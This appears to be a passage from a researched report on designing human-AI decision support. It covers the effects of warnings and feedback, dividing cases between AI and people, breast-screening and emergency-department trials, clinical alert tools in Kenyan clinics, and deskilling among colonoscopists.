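An organisation can also prepare its users without changing the display. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose suitable job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some received only general instructions, some also read that the system could make errors, and others read that they were responsible for the decision. Those told about possible errors checked the applicants' details more thoroughly. Telling people they were responsible had no such effect, perhaps because it gave them a reason to worry but didn't tell them what to look for.

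People who checked more also chose better applicants, but this is only a correlation, since careful people may do both. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports, from three experiments in a medical setting, that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's biases. Any warning would be harmful if it made people equally suspicious of correct advice.

Practice can give users a more exact idea of when to distrust an aid, but only if the aid makes mistakes during the practice. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the first ten suggestions were all correct, and Sánchez explains that they were meant to establish the system's credibility. A demonstration by a vendor who picks the best examples would have a similar effect. Behzad and colleagues instead included two wrong answers among their ten practice cases, the same proportion as in the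 main task.

When an aid is very accurate, random practice cases will rarely include its errors. If it is right 98 per cent of the time, a trainee needs about 150 random cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. A trainer can deliberately add more errors, but should then tell the trainee how rare they are in normal use. Otherwise she will learn to recognise them but also to expect far too many. This advice follows from the arithmetic. None of these experiments compared practice with and without deliberate errors.

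The broadest argument for feedback comes from Berger and colleagues, who reanalyzed the 74 papers in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. In an August 2026 version, they looked at explanations and feedback together. When people received explanations but never learned the right answers, average synergy was −0.31, clearly below zero. When they also learned the right answers, it was 0.30, though the true average could still be zero or slightly negative. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

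Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn how useful an explanation is. Someone who sees many explanations and their outcomes may notice, for example, that the aid is usually wrong when it relies on a patient's age. Someone who doesn't see the outcomes can only judge whether an explanation sounds convincing. Berger and colleagues also found, using case-by-case records from three experiments, that people learned to side with a better-performing AI only when the task gave them informative signals.

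The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 results, compared with 148 for explanations alone. These results again come from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time accounting for one other feature of the experiments, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. This makes it less likely that a single other feature explains the effect, but a combination of features, or one that nobody recorded, could still explain it. The reanalysis is a good reason to run experiments on feedback, but it doesn't show that synergy requires feedback.

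The income experiment offers some indirect support. Every group learned the right answer after each case, yet people who saw only the advice did about as well as people with no AI. Those who did better also saw, for each case, a figure related to whether the AI was right. Feedback probably helps most when users can connect the aid's errors to something they will see again. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people learn when to trust an aid more from exposure than from explanation, because participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the AI any better. But all participants had the same amount of exposure, so the experiment did not test this.

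### Matching the design to the task and the user

No experiment has compared all of these designs on the same task, so the table combines results from different experiments with inferences about where they would apply.

| Situation | Most suitable design | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The user can check the advice quickly | A full explanation that makes errors visible | Experiments with puzzles and short texts; use in professional work is an inference |
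| She cannot check it but soon learns the outcome | Confidence scores or the record on similar cases, with feedback | One experiment with the general public, and comparisons between studies |
| She cannot check it and rarely learns the outcome | Confidence scores that the organisation has tested on its own past cases | Inference |
| She knows important things that the aid does not | Her own answer first, or facts and flags without a recommendation | Separate experiments on each design; their value for this kind of user is an inference |
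| Following wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting right advice | Cognitive forcing | One experiment found less over-reliance; the weighing of harms is an inference |
| The aid is much more accurate than she is, and its errors are not unusually harmful | Plain advice that is easy to accept | Inference from the arithmetic |

The same situation can call for two conflicting designs. For example, a junior doctor may be much less accurate than an aid whose rare errors could kill a patient. Requiring her to answer before seeing the advice would give her many wrong answers to defend, but making the advice easy to accept would let the dangerous errors through. Showing a confidence figure for each case is more promising, because it can encourage her to accept most of the advice and still alert her to some of the errors. It will not alert her to errors that have high confidence figures, and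 even if she doubts the advice, she may not know the right answer.

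## Who should get which support, on which cases?

An organisation can show different employees different advice, and vary it from case to case. It can let the system decide some cases alone, have people decide others without advice, and offer advice on the rest. For example, an insurer could let a program settle routine claims for broken phones, send claims with conflicting witnesses straight to an investigator, and show the investigator the program's estimate on the claims in between.

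To divide the work well, the insurer has to know how accurate its investigators are when they see each possible estimate. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky built a method based on this accuracy and tested it on fact-checking. They revised the paper in August 2026 to cover newer AI models.

### One curve for dividing the work

The method needs a calibrated system that states the probability x that the right answer is "yes". V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x classifies the case correctly. The system alone would answer "yes" whenever x is above 50 per cent, so it would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. It should therefore decide the case alone if:

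V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

Otherwise a person should decide. Suppose the insurer's program estimates the chance of fraud in claims that already look suspicious, and half of these claims turn out to be fraudulent. In the table, the program predicts 5 per cent as often as 95 per cent, and 30 per cent as often as 70 per cent.

| Program's prediction (invented figures) | Share of claims | Program alone | Person shown the prediction, V(x) | Who should decide |
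|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 95% | 60% | 95% | 88% | Program |
| 30% or 70% | 30% | 70% | 72% | Person |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 65% | Person |
| All claims | 100% | 83.0% | 80.9% | Both: 85.1% |

Dividing the claims between the program and investigators gives better results than leaving them all to the program or all to investigators who see its predictions. The investigators improve on the program only for claims where its predictions are uncertain.

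V also helps the insurer decide whether to show investigators the predictions on the claims they handle. If the program hid them, the investigators would know only that half of these claims were fraudulent. That is the same as seeing "50 per cent" every time, so they would be right on 65 per cent of these claims, and overall accuracy would fall to 83 per cent. The insurer could recover most of the loss by letting the program also decide the claims it rates at 30 and 70 per cent, which would raise overall accuracy to 84.5 per cent.

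Showing the exact prediction is best when V is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards like a bowl. A person who sees 30 per cent on one claim and 70 per cent on another is then right more often than a person who sees 50 per cent on both. V may not be convex if, for example, people stop looking at the evidence whenever a prediction is fairly close to 0 or 100 per cent. It may then be better to show some predictions less precisely or hide them.

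All of this depends on the assumption that a person's accuracy is determined only by the probability she sees. If she sees 70 per cent, her accuracy must be the same whether that figure is an exact prediction or an average of predictions of 50 and 90 per cent. If the assumption holds, a designer can measure V once and predict the results of untested designs. It will not hold exactly if the claims that are easy for the program are also easy for people.

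A person who used the program's predictions perfectly would be at least as accurate as the program, because she could always copy its answer. If accuracy is the only concern, the program should therefore decide alone only where people use its predictions poorly.

### The fact-checking experiment

In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. About 65 per cent of the statements in the database were true. Participants could search the web and saw a calibrated prediction from GPT-4o, which had no internet access. They learned the right answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

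Participants were right 73.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3 per cent. Which of them did better depended on how sure GPT-4o was. When it put the chance that a statement was true at 50 per cent, participants were right 62 per cent of the time, so they added information. When it put the chance below 33 or above 69 per cent, they did worse than they would have by copying it. They also spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure.

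Agarwal and colleagues estimated V from these results, found no sign that it wasn't convex, and predicted how five designs would perform. They then tested all five on 2,000 new participants, who judged eight statements under each design. Human time in the table is an average over all statements, including those that nobody looked at.

| Who decided | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
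|---|---|---|---|
| People, without predictions | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with exact predictions | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, with one of three rounded predictions | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| GPT-4o where confident, people elsewhere without predictions | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| GPT-4o where confident, people elsewhere with predictions | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

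The best design beat GPT-4o alone by 1.6 percentage points and people who saw every prediction by 2.6. But once GPT-4o was deciding the statements it was confident about, showing people its predictions on the others added 0.2 points, which chance could easily explain. V is almost flat in the middle, so it makes little difference whether a person sees 40 or 60 per cent. The confident predictions could have helped people most, but GPT-4o had already decided those statements.

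Assistance helps much more when a person has to make every decision. In that case, showing the predictions raised accuracy by 3.5 points, and three rounded figures (24, 57 and 81 per cent) worked as well as exact ones. An organisation that cannot automate any decisions therefore has good reason to offer support, and a simple display may be enough.

The method was most clearly wrong about people working without predictions, who did 1.6 points better than it forecast. This is probably because the statements on which GPT-4o was confident were also slightly easier for people. That difference in difficulty violates the assumption behind V, but not by enough to change the ranking of the designs.

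Participants underused the predictions mainly because they overrated their own knowledge. Twenty-nine per cent of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1.

A designer might try to overcome this stubbornness by exaggerating, such as by displaying 100 per cent whenever the real prediction is 75 per cent or more. The researchers calculated that this would raise accuracy to 74.7 per cent if people took the figures at face value. Once people learned what the figures meant, accuracy would drop to 73.3 per cent, slightly worse than with the real predictions.

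Professionals may respond differently. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring, who also worked on the chest X-ray experiment, says that overconfidence was not why the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The AI made them more accurate when it was confident and less accurate when it was unsure. That harm is a stronger reason to withhold advice on uncertain cases than the fact-checkers' results provide.

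The method can also forecast how a better AI would change the division of work. GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, classified 86.4 per cent of a sample of the statements correctly when it could search the web. People who saw all its predictions would be right 83 per cent of the time, according to the estimated V. The best division would still give people about 14 per cent of the statements, compared with 45 per cent under GPT-4o. It would be less than half a percentage point more accurate than Sol alone, so an employer would be unlikely to pay people to do that checking.

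No participants worked with Sol, so this forecast assumes that people would treat its predictions as they treated GPT-4o's. The researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol and the database disagreed, and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Sol's real accuracy is therefore probably well above 86 per cent, which further weakens the case for human checking. But the participants were amateurs with no inside knowledge of the statements. An investigator who can telephone a witness would have a different V, and it might make sense to give them many more of the cases.

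### Systems that learn when to hand over

Agarwal and colleagues divide cases by the system's prediction. In learning to defer, the system also learns which cases each person judges well. Suppose a program that identifies birds has 70 per cent confidence in its answer for a blurry photograph and 90 per cent for a sharp photograph of a gull. If the human expert is right about 55 per cent of blurry photographs and 98 per cent of gulls, the program should identify the bird in the blurry photograph itself and pass the gull to the expert, even though its confidence is higher for the gull.

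*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) includes a test with three experts. The researchers sorted labels that real people had given to small photographs into three groups, treated each group as one expert, and added errors so that each expert was reliable on only some categories. The penalty for consulting an expert was a twentieth of the penalty for a wrong answer. Compared with a simple rule that picked an expert at random whenever the system's confidence fell below 50 per cent, the learned method sent photographs to experts who were substantially more accurate on them.

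The experts' answers had been recorded beforehand, so they could not reflect any reaction to being sent only certain photographs. In practice, people do react to this kind of selection. Suppose GPT-4o classified as true every statement it gave more than a 58 per cent chance of being true, and left the rest to people. If people answered as they had when judging all the statements, they would be right about 61 per cent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues predict 65 per cent, because people would know that a larger share of the remaining statements was false and would adjust their answers.

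Data is another obstacle. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that each training case includes the correct answer and the experts' answers, and that conditions stay the same after training. A hospital may have years of diagnoses on file, but usually only from the one or two doctors who saw each patient. If one of those doctors retires or improves, the system will divide work using outdated information.

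### The case for separate roles

Rajpurkar and Topol argued in a 2025 editorial that radiologists and AI should have clearly separate roles. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, they believe radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, and that neither constant assistance nor full automation works best. They propose three arrangements. The AI can do the first part of the work, such as gathering a patient's history from the records, before the radiologist interprets the images. The radiologist can go first and leave the AI to draft the report. Or the department can divide the cases, with the AI handling some, radiologists handling others, and both working on the rest.

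A department could also switch between them. For example, a trauma centre might let the AI read chest X-rays first at night and have the doctor go first when teaching trainees. According to the editorial, quoted in Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, a merged process can lead to both "automation neglect and automation bias".

Dividing the cases prevents both problems when only one party handles a case, since a radiologist can't misuse advice she never sees. Dividing the steps of a single case offers less protection. If the AI leaves an earlier cancer out of its summary of the records, the radiologist starts with the wrong picture and has no obvious reason to check the records herself. The editorial offers no test of its argument, and its authors call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes.

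### Breast screening as a test of divided work

The Swedish MASAI trial tested divided work in breast screening with more than 100,000 women. One radiologist read examinations that the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those that it scored 10. About a tenth of examinations score 10, so each needed 1.1 readings on average instead of two, which accounts for nearly all of the 44 per cent fall in reading workload.

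The three programmes in the table divided the work differently. Arrows run from reading without AI to reading with it.

| Programme | How the work was divided | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled for more tests | Reading workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI) | AI chose between one and two radiologists and marked suspicious areas | 5.0 → 6.4 | No significant rise | −44% |
| Spain | AI alone cleared low-risk examinations; two radiologists read the rest with its help | 6.3 → 7.3 | 4.8% → 5.5% | −64% |
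| Germany | AI tagged likely normal examinations and raised alerts on suspicious ones; radiologists decided all of them | 5.7 → 6.7 | 3.8% → 3.7% | Not measured directly |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, notes that most of the additional cancers in MASAI were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. It takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, the detection of tumours that would never have caused harm. The numbers of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds, make this less certain. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without, a difference of about 0.2 per thousand women, although screening with AI had found 1.4 more cancers per thousand. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found before the next screening round. Some would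 probably have been found at that round or later, and others perhaps never. Only the results of later rounds can show how many belong to each group.

The trial's standard for "no worse" allowed up to 20 per cent more interval cancers with AI. Gommers and colleagues estimate that there were 12 per cent fewer, with an uncertainty range from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. They also counted fewer large interval cancers with AI (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), but they present these counts only as descriptions.

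In MASAI, at least one radiologist still looked at every examination. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports the Spanish trial, in which the AI cleared low-risk examinations with no human reading. Researchers applied this procedure to 31,301 women in parallel with the usual one, in which two radiologists read every examination. The AI procedure found one more cancer per thousand women but recalled about seven more women per thousand, and it did not meet the trial's standard for recalls.

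The German figures in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* come from 463,094 women in routine screening. The women were not randomly assigned to the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* also reports that radiologists spent less time on examinations the AI had tagged as normal. In effect, they were dividing the work themselves, though nobody had formally handed any of it to the AI.

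Another arrangement keeps the AI from influencing the radiologists' first readings, though it saves them no time. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it.

In November 2026, England began a £10 million trial of AI in breast cancer screening that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The trial will test at 30 sites whether software can replace the second human reader of mammograms (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists, the professional body for British radiologists, welcomed the trial but warned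 that it would not remove the immediate need for more radiologists (*Real potential but not a quick fix*).

### Fitting support to the person

A system can also adapt its support to the person using it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, designed an algorithm that advises users only when advice is likely to help them. In a large experiment, it improved people's decisions significantly more than constant advice did. People also learned more and responded better to the advice they received. One plausible reason is that people find it harder to ignore advice that comes only when they need it.

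In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a tool called Modiste that chooses between forms of support, such as a language model's answer or the consensus of experts. Starting with no information about the user, it tries different forms on different kinds of case, records how well the user does, and gradually settles on whatever has worked best for that person. Experiments with real users suggest that Modiste is useful when people need different support on different tasks.

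One person's results are very noisy, which makes it hard to tell whether advice helps them. Suppose a user is right 70 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with advice. After 30 cases with advice and 30 without, the advice will appear to make her less accurate about a third of the time, purely by chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the five-point gain by the usual statistical standard, an organisation would need about 1,250 cases of each kind. By the time she finished them, she might have become better at the task, or the supplier might have updated the system.

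A system can reduce this problem by starting with what works for the average user and moving away from it only as evidence about the individual builds up. It will make fewer bad choices early on, but it will take longer to recognise someone who is unusual.

Personalising support may add little, even with good data. Agarwal and colleagues grouped their fact-checkers by understanding of the instructions, early performance, effort and overconfidence. The groups had different V curves, but a separate policy for each raised predicted accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The shared policy was already close to the best one for each group, and small departures from the best policy lowered accuracy only slightly.

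### How an organisation can test a division of work

An organisation can decide how to divide its own cases by measuring the accuracy of its staff alone, the system alone, and its staff with the system. The procedure below combines these studies' methods with some arithmetic.

1. **Collect cases with known answers.** They should resemble the organisation's normal work, and the system should not have seen them in training. Someone should also check a sample of the answers, since errors in the records can make a good system look worse than it is.

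2. **Test people and the system separately, then together.** Each person should do some cases alone and others with the system, with chance deciding which. If she did the same cases both ways, she might remember them.

3. **Include enough of the system's errors.** A system that is right 95 per cent of the time makes only about five errors in 100 cases, too few to show how people respond to them. The organisation can add more errors and then correct for them in the calculation. If people are right in 92 per cent of cases where the system is right and 30 per cent where it is wrong, their accuracy in normal use would be (.95 × .92) + (.05 × .30) = .889. In a test where half of the advice was wrong, it would be .61. People may also become more suspicious when they meet so many errors, so some of them should work through an ordinary mix.

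4. **Sort the results by the system's prediction.** This gives a rough version of V. The system is a candidate to decide alone wherever it is more accurate than people who see its predictions, provided that the errors it makes there are no more harmful than theirs.

5. **Choose the design on one set of cases and evaluate it on another.** Suppose ten designs are all right 80 per cent of the time, and the organisation tests each on 200 cases. The best of them will on average appear to be right about 84 per cent of the time through luck alone. The same applies to choosing which employees should get advice, as split sampling showed for the radiologists.

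6. **Run the system in the background before relying on it.** Staff carry on as usual while the organisation records what the system would have done.

The fact-checking experiment is a good model for the fifth step, because the researchers estimated V on one group of people and tested the resulting designs on another. All their predictions came within 1.6 percentage points of the results. If they had only reported how well the best design fitted the original data, readers could not have known how much of its advantage was luck.

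Google's tests in British breast screening show why a trial run at the sites matters. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the AI found more cancers than the first human reader on 115,973 past mammograms. But when the researchers ran it in the background at 12 sites, they had to reset the score at which it flagged a woman for recall, because the new images differed from the old ones.

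An update can have a similar effect. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the older version of a screening program gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found by screening, and the newer version to 93.5 per cent. That is an improvement, but a rule such as "two radiologists for every score of 10" now divides the cancers differently. After each update, the organisation should repeat at least the test of the system alone.

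### Objections to dividing the work

If a system decides the cases it is confident about, nobody will catch the errors it makes on them. In the insurance example, the program decides 600 of every 1,000 claims and gets 30 of them (5 per cent) wrong. But investigators who saw its predictions would get 72 of the same 600 (12 per cent) wrong. Sending these claims to people would correct some of the program's errors but introduce a larger number of new ones.

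That reply depends on the program's calibration, which can fail on a new kind of fraud or a rare type of patient. It also depends on all errors being equally harmful. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian simulation in which radiologists would read only the examinations that an AI classified as high-risk. This would reduce human reading by about 70 per cent but miss 2.7 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. A health service could reasonably refuse that trade-off, or accept it if the time saved let radiologists find more cancers elsewhere.

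Regular random checks provide some protection. If an insurer has people investigate 300 randomly chosen claims that the program decided, and they find no errors, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. This works only if the investigation shows whether each decision was correct, which a second glance by someone less accurate than the program would not do. In medicine, finding out may take years. In the German screening programme, radiologists rejected some of the AI's alerts, and researchers need two to three years of follow-up to learn whether those women had cancer.

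Responsibility can also become unclear. When a radiologist misses a tumour, the hospital knows who read the image. If a program cleared the examination, the fault might lie with the supplier, the manager who set the threshold, or nobody in particular. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the Spanish researchers themselves called for studies of the legal and safety questions raised by unread examinations. The leaders of MASAI were more cautious. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Gommers says that the trial does not support replacing health professionals, since at least one radiologist still has to read each examination.

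Dividing cases between people and an AI system can make responsibility clearer than sharing every decision, provided that the organisation records who or what decided each case. A radiologist who approves hundreds of AI results a day is officially responsible for errors she had little chance of catching. If the cases are formally divided, she is responsible for those she reads, and a named manager is responsible for the threshold and the checks on the rest. Some laws require human oversight however accurate the system is, so an organisation may not be allowed to divide cases this way.

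Employees may object that personalised support treats them unequally. A doctor who loses access to an aid, or who has to use one while her colleague does not, may see this as a judgment on her competence. Her objection is reasonable if the decision rests on 60 noisy cases. An organisation can avoid most of the problem by choosing which cases get support instead of which people do. The fact-checking results also favour this approach, since separate policies for different groups gained so little there. Where individual differences are large enough to matter, the organisation should base the decision on each person's measured results with and without the aid, confirm it on new cases, and let people retake the test.

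## What changes when a system is used at work?

In most experiments on decision support, the advice appears on the screen whether or not participants want it, and the system is wrong often enough for researchers to study its errors. Participants also have little else to do. A doctor at work decides whether to open the system, and she may see 15 patients in a shift and consult it about five of them. If it is wrong once in 100 cases, it will give her wrong advice about once every 20 shifts, and without prompt feedback she may not recognise the error.

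Differences between the laboratory and the workplace can change how much an aid helps. Suppose an aid raises accuracy by ten percentage points in a laboratory where everyone sees its advice. If doctors at work consult it in three cases out of ten, regardless of difficulty, the gain shrinks to three points. They could keep most of the gain if those were the cases they would otherwise have got wrong. When an aid makes fewer errors, it misleads people less often, but they also get less practice at spotting bad advice.

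Few studies measure how using a system affects patients. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 121 reported favourable results. Most measured performance on a single task over a short period. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions, only four judged the system by patient outcomes. Strong and colleagues warn against treating the 121 favourable results as a success rate, because the studies measured very different things and many were done in controlled settings.

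### Consulting the aid less as the shift goes on

SHAKED is a decision support system built from several large language models. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a four-week test with 1,138 patients in a busy emergency department. Doctors in one unit could use the system, while those in a parallel unit worked as usual. Experts rated 99 of 100 sampled answers as clinically appropriate, yet use of the system fell from 68 to 30 per cent over the four weeks.

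Use also fell within each shift. The odds that a doctor would open the program fell by 28 per cent with each additional hour (odds ratio 0.72, 95 per cent interval 0.62 to 0.83). If the odds fell steadily at that rate, a doctor with a 50 per cent chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 21 per cent chance after four hours and a 7 per cent chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but the odds ratio is evidence only that use fell as the shift went on. The department may have been busier later in the shift. Or a doctor who had consulted the program about chest pain in the morning may not have needed to consult it again in the afternoon, which would be harmless. Fatigue would be more worrying, because doctors would lose the help when they were most likely to make mistakes. The hospital could investigate by opening the program automatically for a random half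 of late-shift patients and comparing doctors' decisions for them with those for the other half.

The pathologists who worked against a countdown relied on their AI slightly more. This is compatible with the result for the emergency doctors if hurried people choose whatever takes least effort. The AI's estimate was already on the pathologists' screens, so adopting it saved work, while the emergency doctors had to stop and open a program.

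Patients spent an average of 4.9 hours in the department with or without SHAKED. Consultations were about nine minutes shorter with it, a difference that chance could explain. Neither figure measures whether the doctors made better decisions. Doctors chose when to use the system, and the odds that they used it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Comparing the patients they asked about with those they didn't would therefore be misleading, because the first group may have been harder to treat. A fair test compares all patients whose doctors had access with all those whose doctors did not.

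### Alerts and alert fatigue

A program that starts automatically does not depend on a tired doctor's decision to open it. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, switched to an automatic version of AI Consult, a tool that looks for errors in clinicians' notes. Clinicians had to click a button to get feedback from the first version, and they used it in about 60 per cent of visits. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the second version, which used GPT-4o to check the notes in the background at each step of the visit. A green tick meant no concern, and a yellow bell marked advice that the clinician could open or ignore. Only a red alert interrupted the clinician, who had to acknowledge it before continuing but could then leave her decision unchanged.

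Interruptions can cause alert fatigue, the tendency to stop responding to alerts after seeing too many unhelpful ones. A more sensitive system can therefore prevent less harm than a less sensitive one.

| Invented figures, per 1,000 prescriptions | Strict setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 40 | 200 |
| Real dangers among them | 20 | 30 |
| Share of those dangers the user acts on | 80% | 40% |
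| Dangers averted | 16 | 12 |

The sensitive setting would avert more dangers only if users acted on more than 53 per cent of the real ones (16 ÷ 30).

Penda found the right setting by trial and error. An early version raised red alerts whenever parts of the patient's history were missing. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed clinicians' work too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert made the program check the clinician's unfinished notes, which produced more red alerts.

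Timing also mattered. Penda first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and taking it back was awkward. The final version checked each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moved on to the next.

### Getting people to respond

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. For the clinicians without access, the program recorded the alerts it would have shown.

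At first the alerts made little difference. Among clinicians with and without the tool, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then began an active rollout. Respected colleagues coached clinicians, and managers told each one how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. The share fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the rest.

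Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then judged the records of 5,666 visits. The table shows how much less common errors were among clinicians with the tool.

| Type of error | First month | During the active rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

Treatment errors fell from about 57 to 49 per cent of visits during the rollout. The first-month figures for diagnosis and treatment could be due to chance. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because clinicians had also gained practice with the tool and engineers had cut its response time to under three seconds during the first month.

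Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer red alerts when it first checked each part of their notes. The share of visits with at least one such alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning. The clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert, and the physicians' ratings cannot rule this out because the physicians based them on the same notes.

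The colours did give some indication of which visits had treatment errors. The physicians found errors in 68 per cent of visits where the final treatment check was red, 54 per cent where it was yellow and 34 per cent where it was green. A clinician who took a green tick as approval would still have missed many errors.

### Better notes, but healthier patients?

A tool that prompts clinicians for missing details will improve the notes even if patients' care stays the same. When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8 per cent of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of other patients. Chance could explain this gap, and about 60 per cent of patients did not respond. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

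Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured how nearly the same tool affected patients' health in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial published in 2026. They randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers (trained practitioners who are not physicians) to work with or without the tool, and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others.

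Those raw percentages are slightly misleading because the two groups of officers saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. At one clinic, the group with the tool saw 1,088 patients and the other group saw 401. After adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23 per cent, with an interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. In absolute terms, the effect could range from 13 fewer failures per thousand patients to one more.

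Reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of officers with the tool. But the tool did not clearly change how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or malaria drugs incorrectly. It may have improved the notes more than the care, or it may have had a real but modest benefit that the trial was too small to detect. If the tool reduced treatment failures by 13 per cent, the same proportion by which treatment errors fell in the earlier study, a trial would need more than 80,000 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the reduction.

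Officers also ignored a lot of good advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 195 fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all, so at least 150 of the alerts they ignored were among the 918 judged safe and appropriate. The panel considered 716 of the officers' 1,000 responses unjustified. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its results are probably closer to what a clinic would get by just switching it on.

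### Do people lose skill?

Using an aid every day may change how well people work without it. In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and their doctors then performed some examinations with it and some without. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). All 19 doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 examinations.

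A comparison over time cannot separate a loss of skill from other changes. Sánchez lists existing trends, seasonal variation and a different mix of patients as possible explanations. The later patients included more men, who have adenomas more often, which makes the fall in adenoma detection harder to attribute to the mix of patients. However, Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. It is also unclear whether the later patients who had unaided examinations were chosen at random.

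The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, compared with 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced, although pooled randomised trials had found that such AI raises detection from 37 to 45 per cent. The doctors may have become less attentive even with the AI switched on, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the three-point gap may be chance. Yuichi Mori, the senior author, suggests that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI if regular use had already weakened the skills of the doctors who worked without it for comparison.

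In a later Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2026). They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
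| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group's unaided performance had clearly changed. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a loss of skill. The data are consistent with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent among the experienced doctors. The less experienced doctors had also been practising for well over a year between the first and last phases, and what they learned could have hidden a loss.

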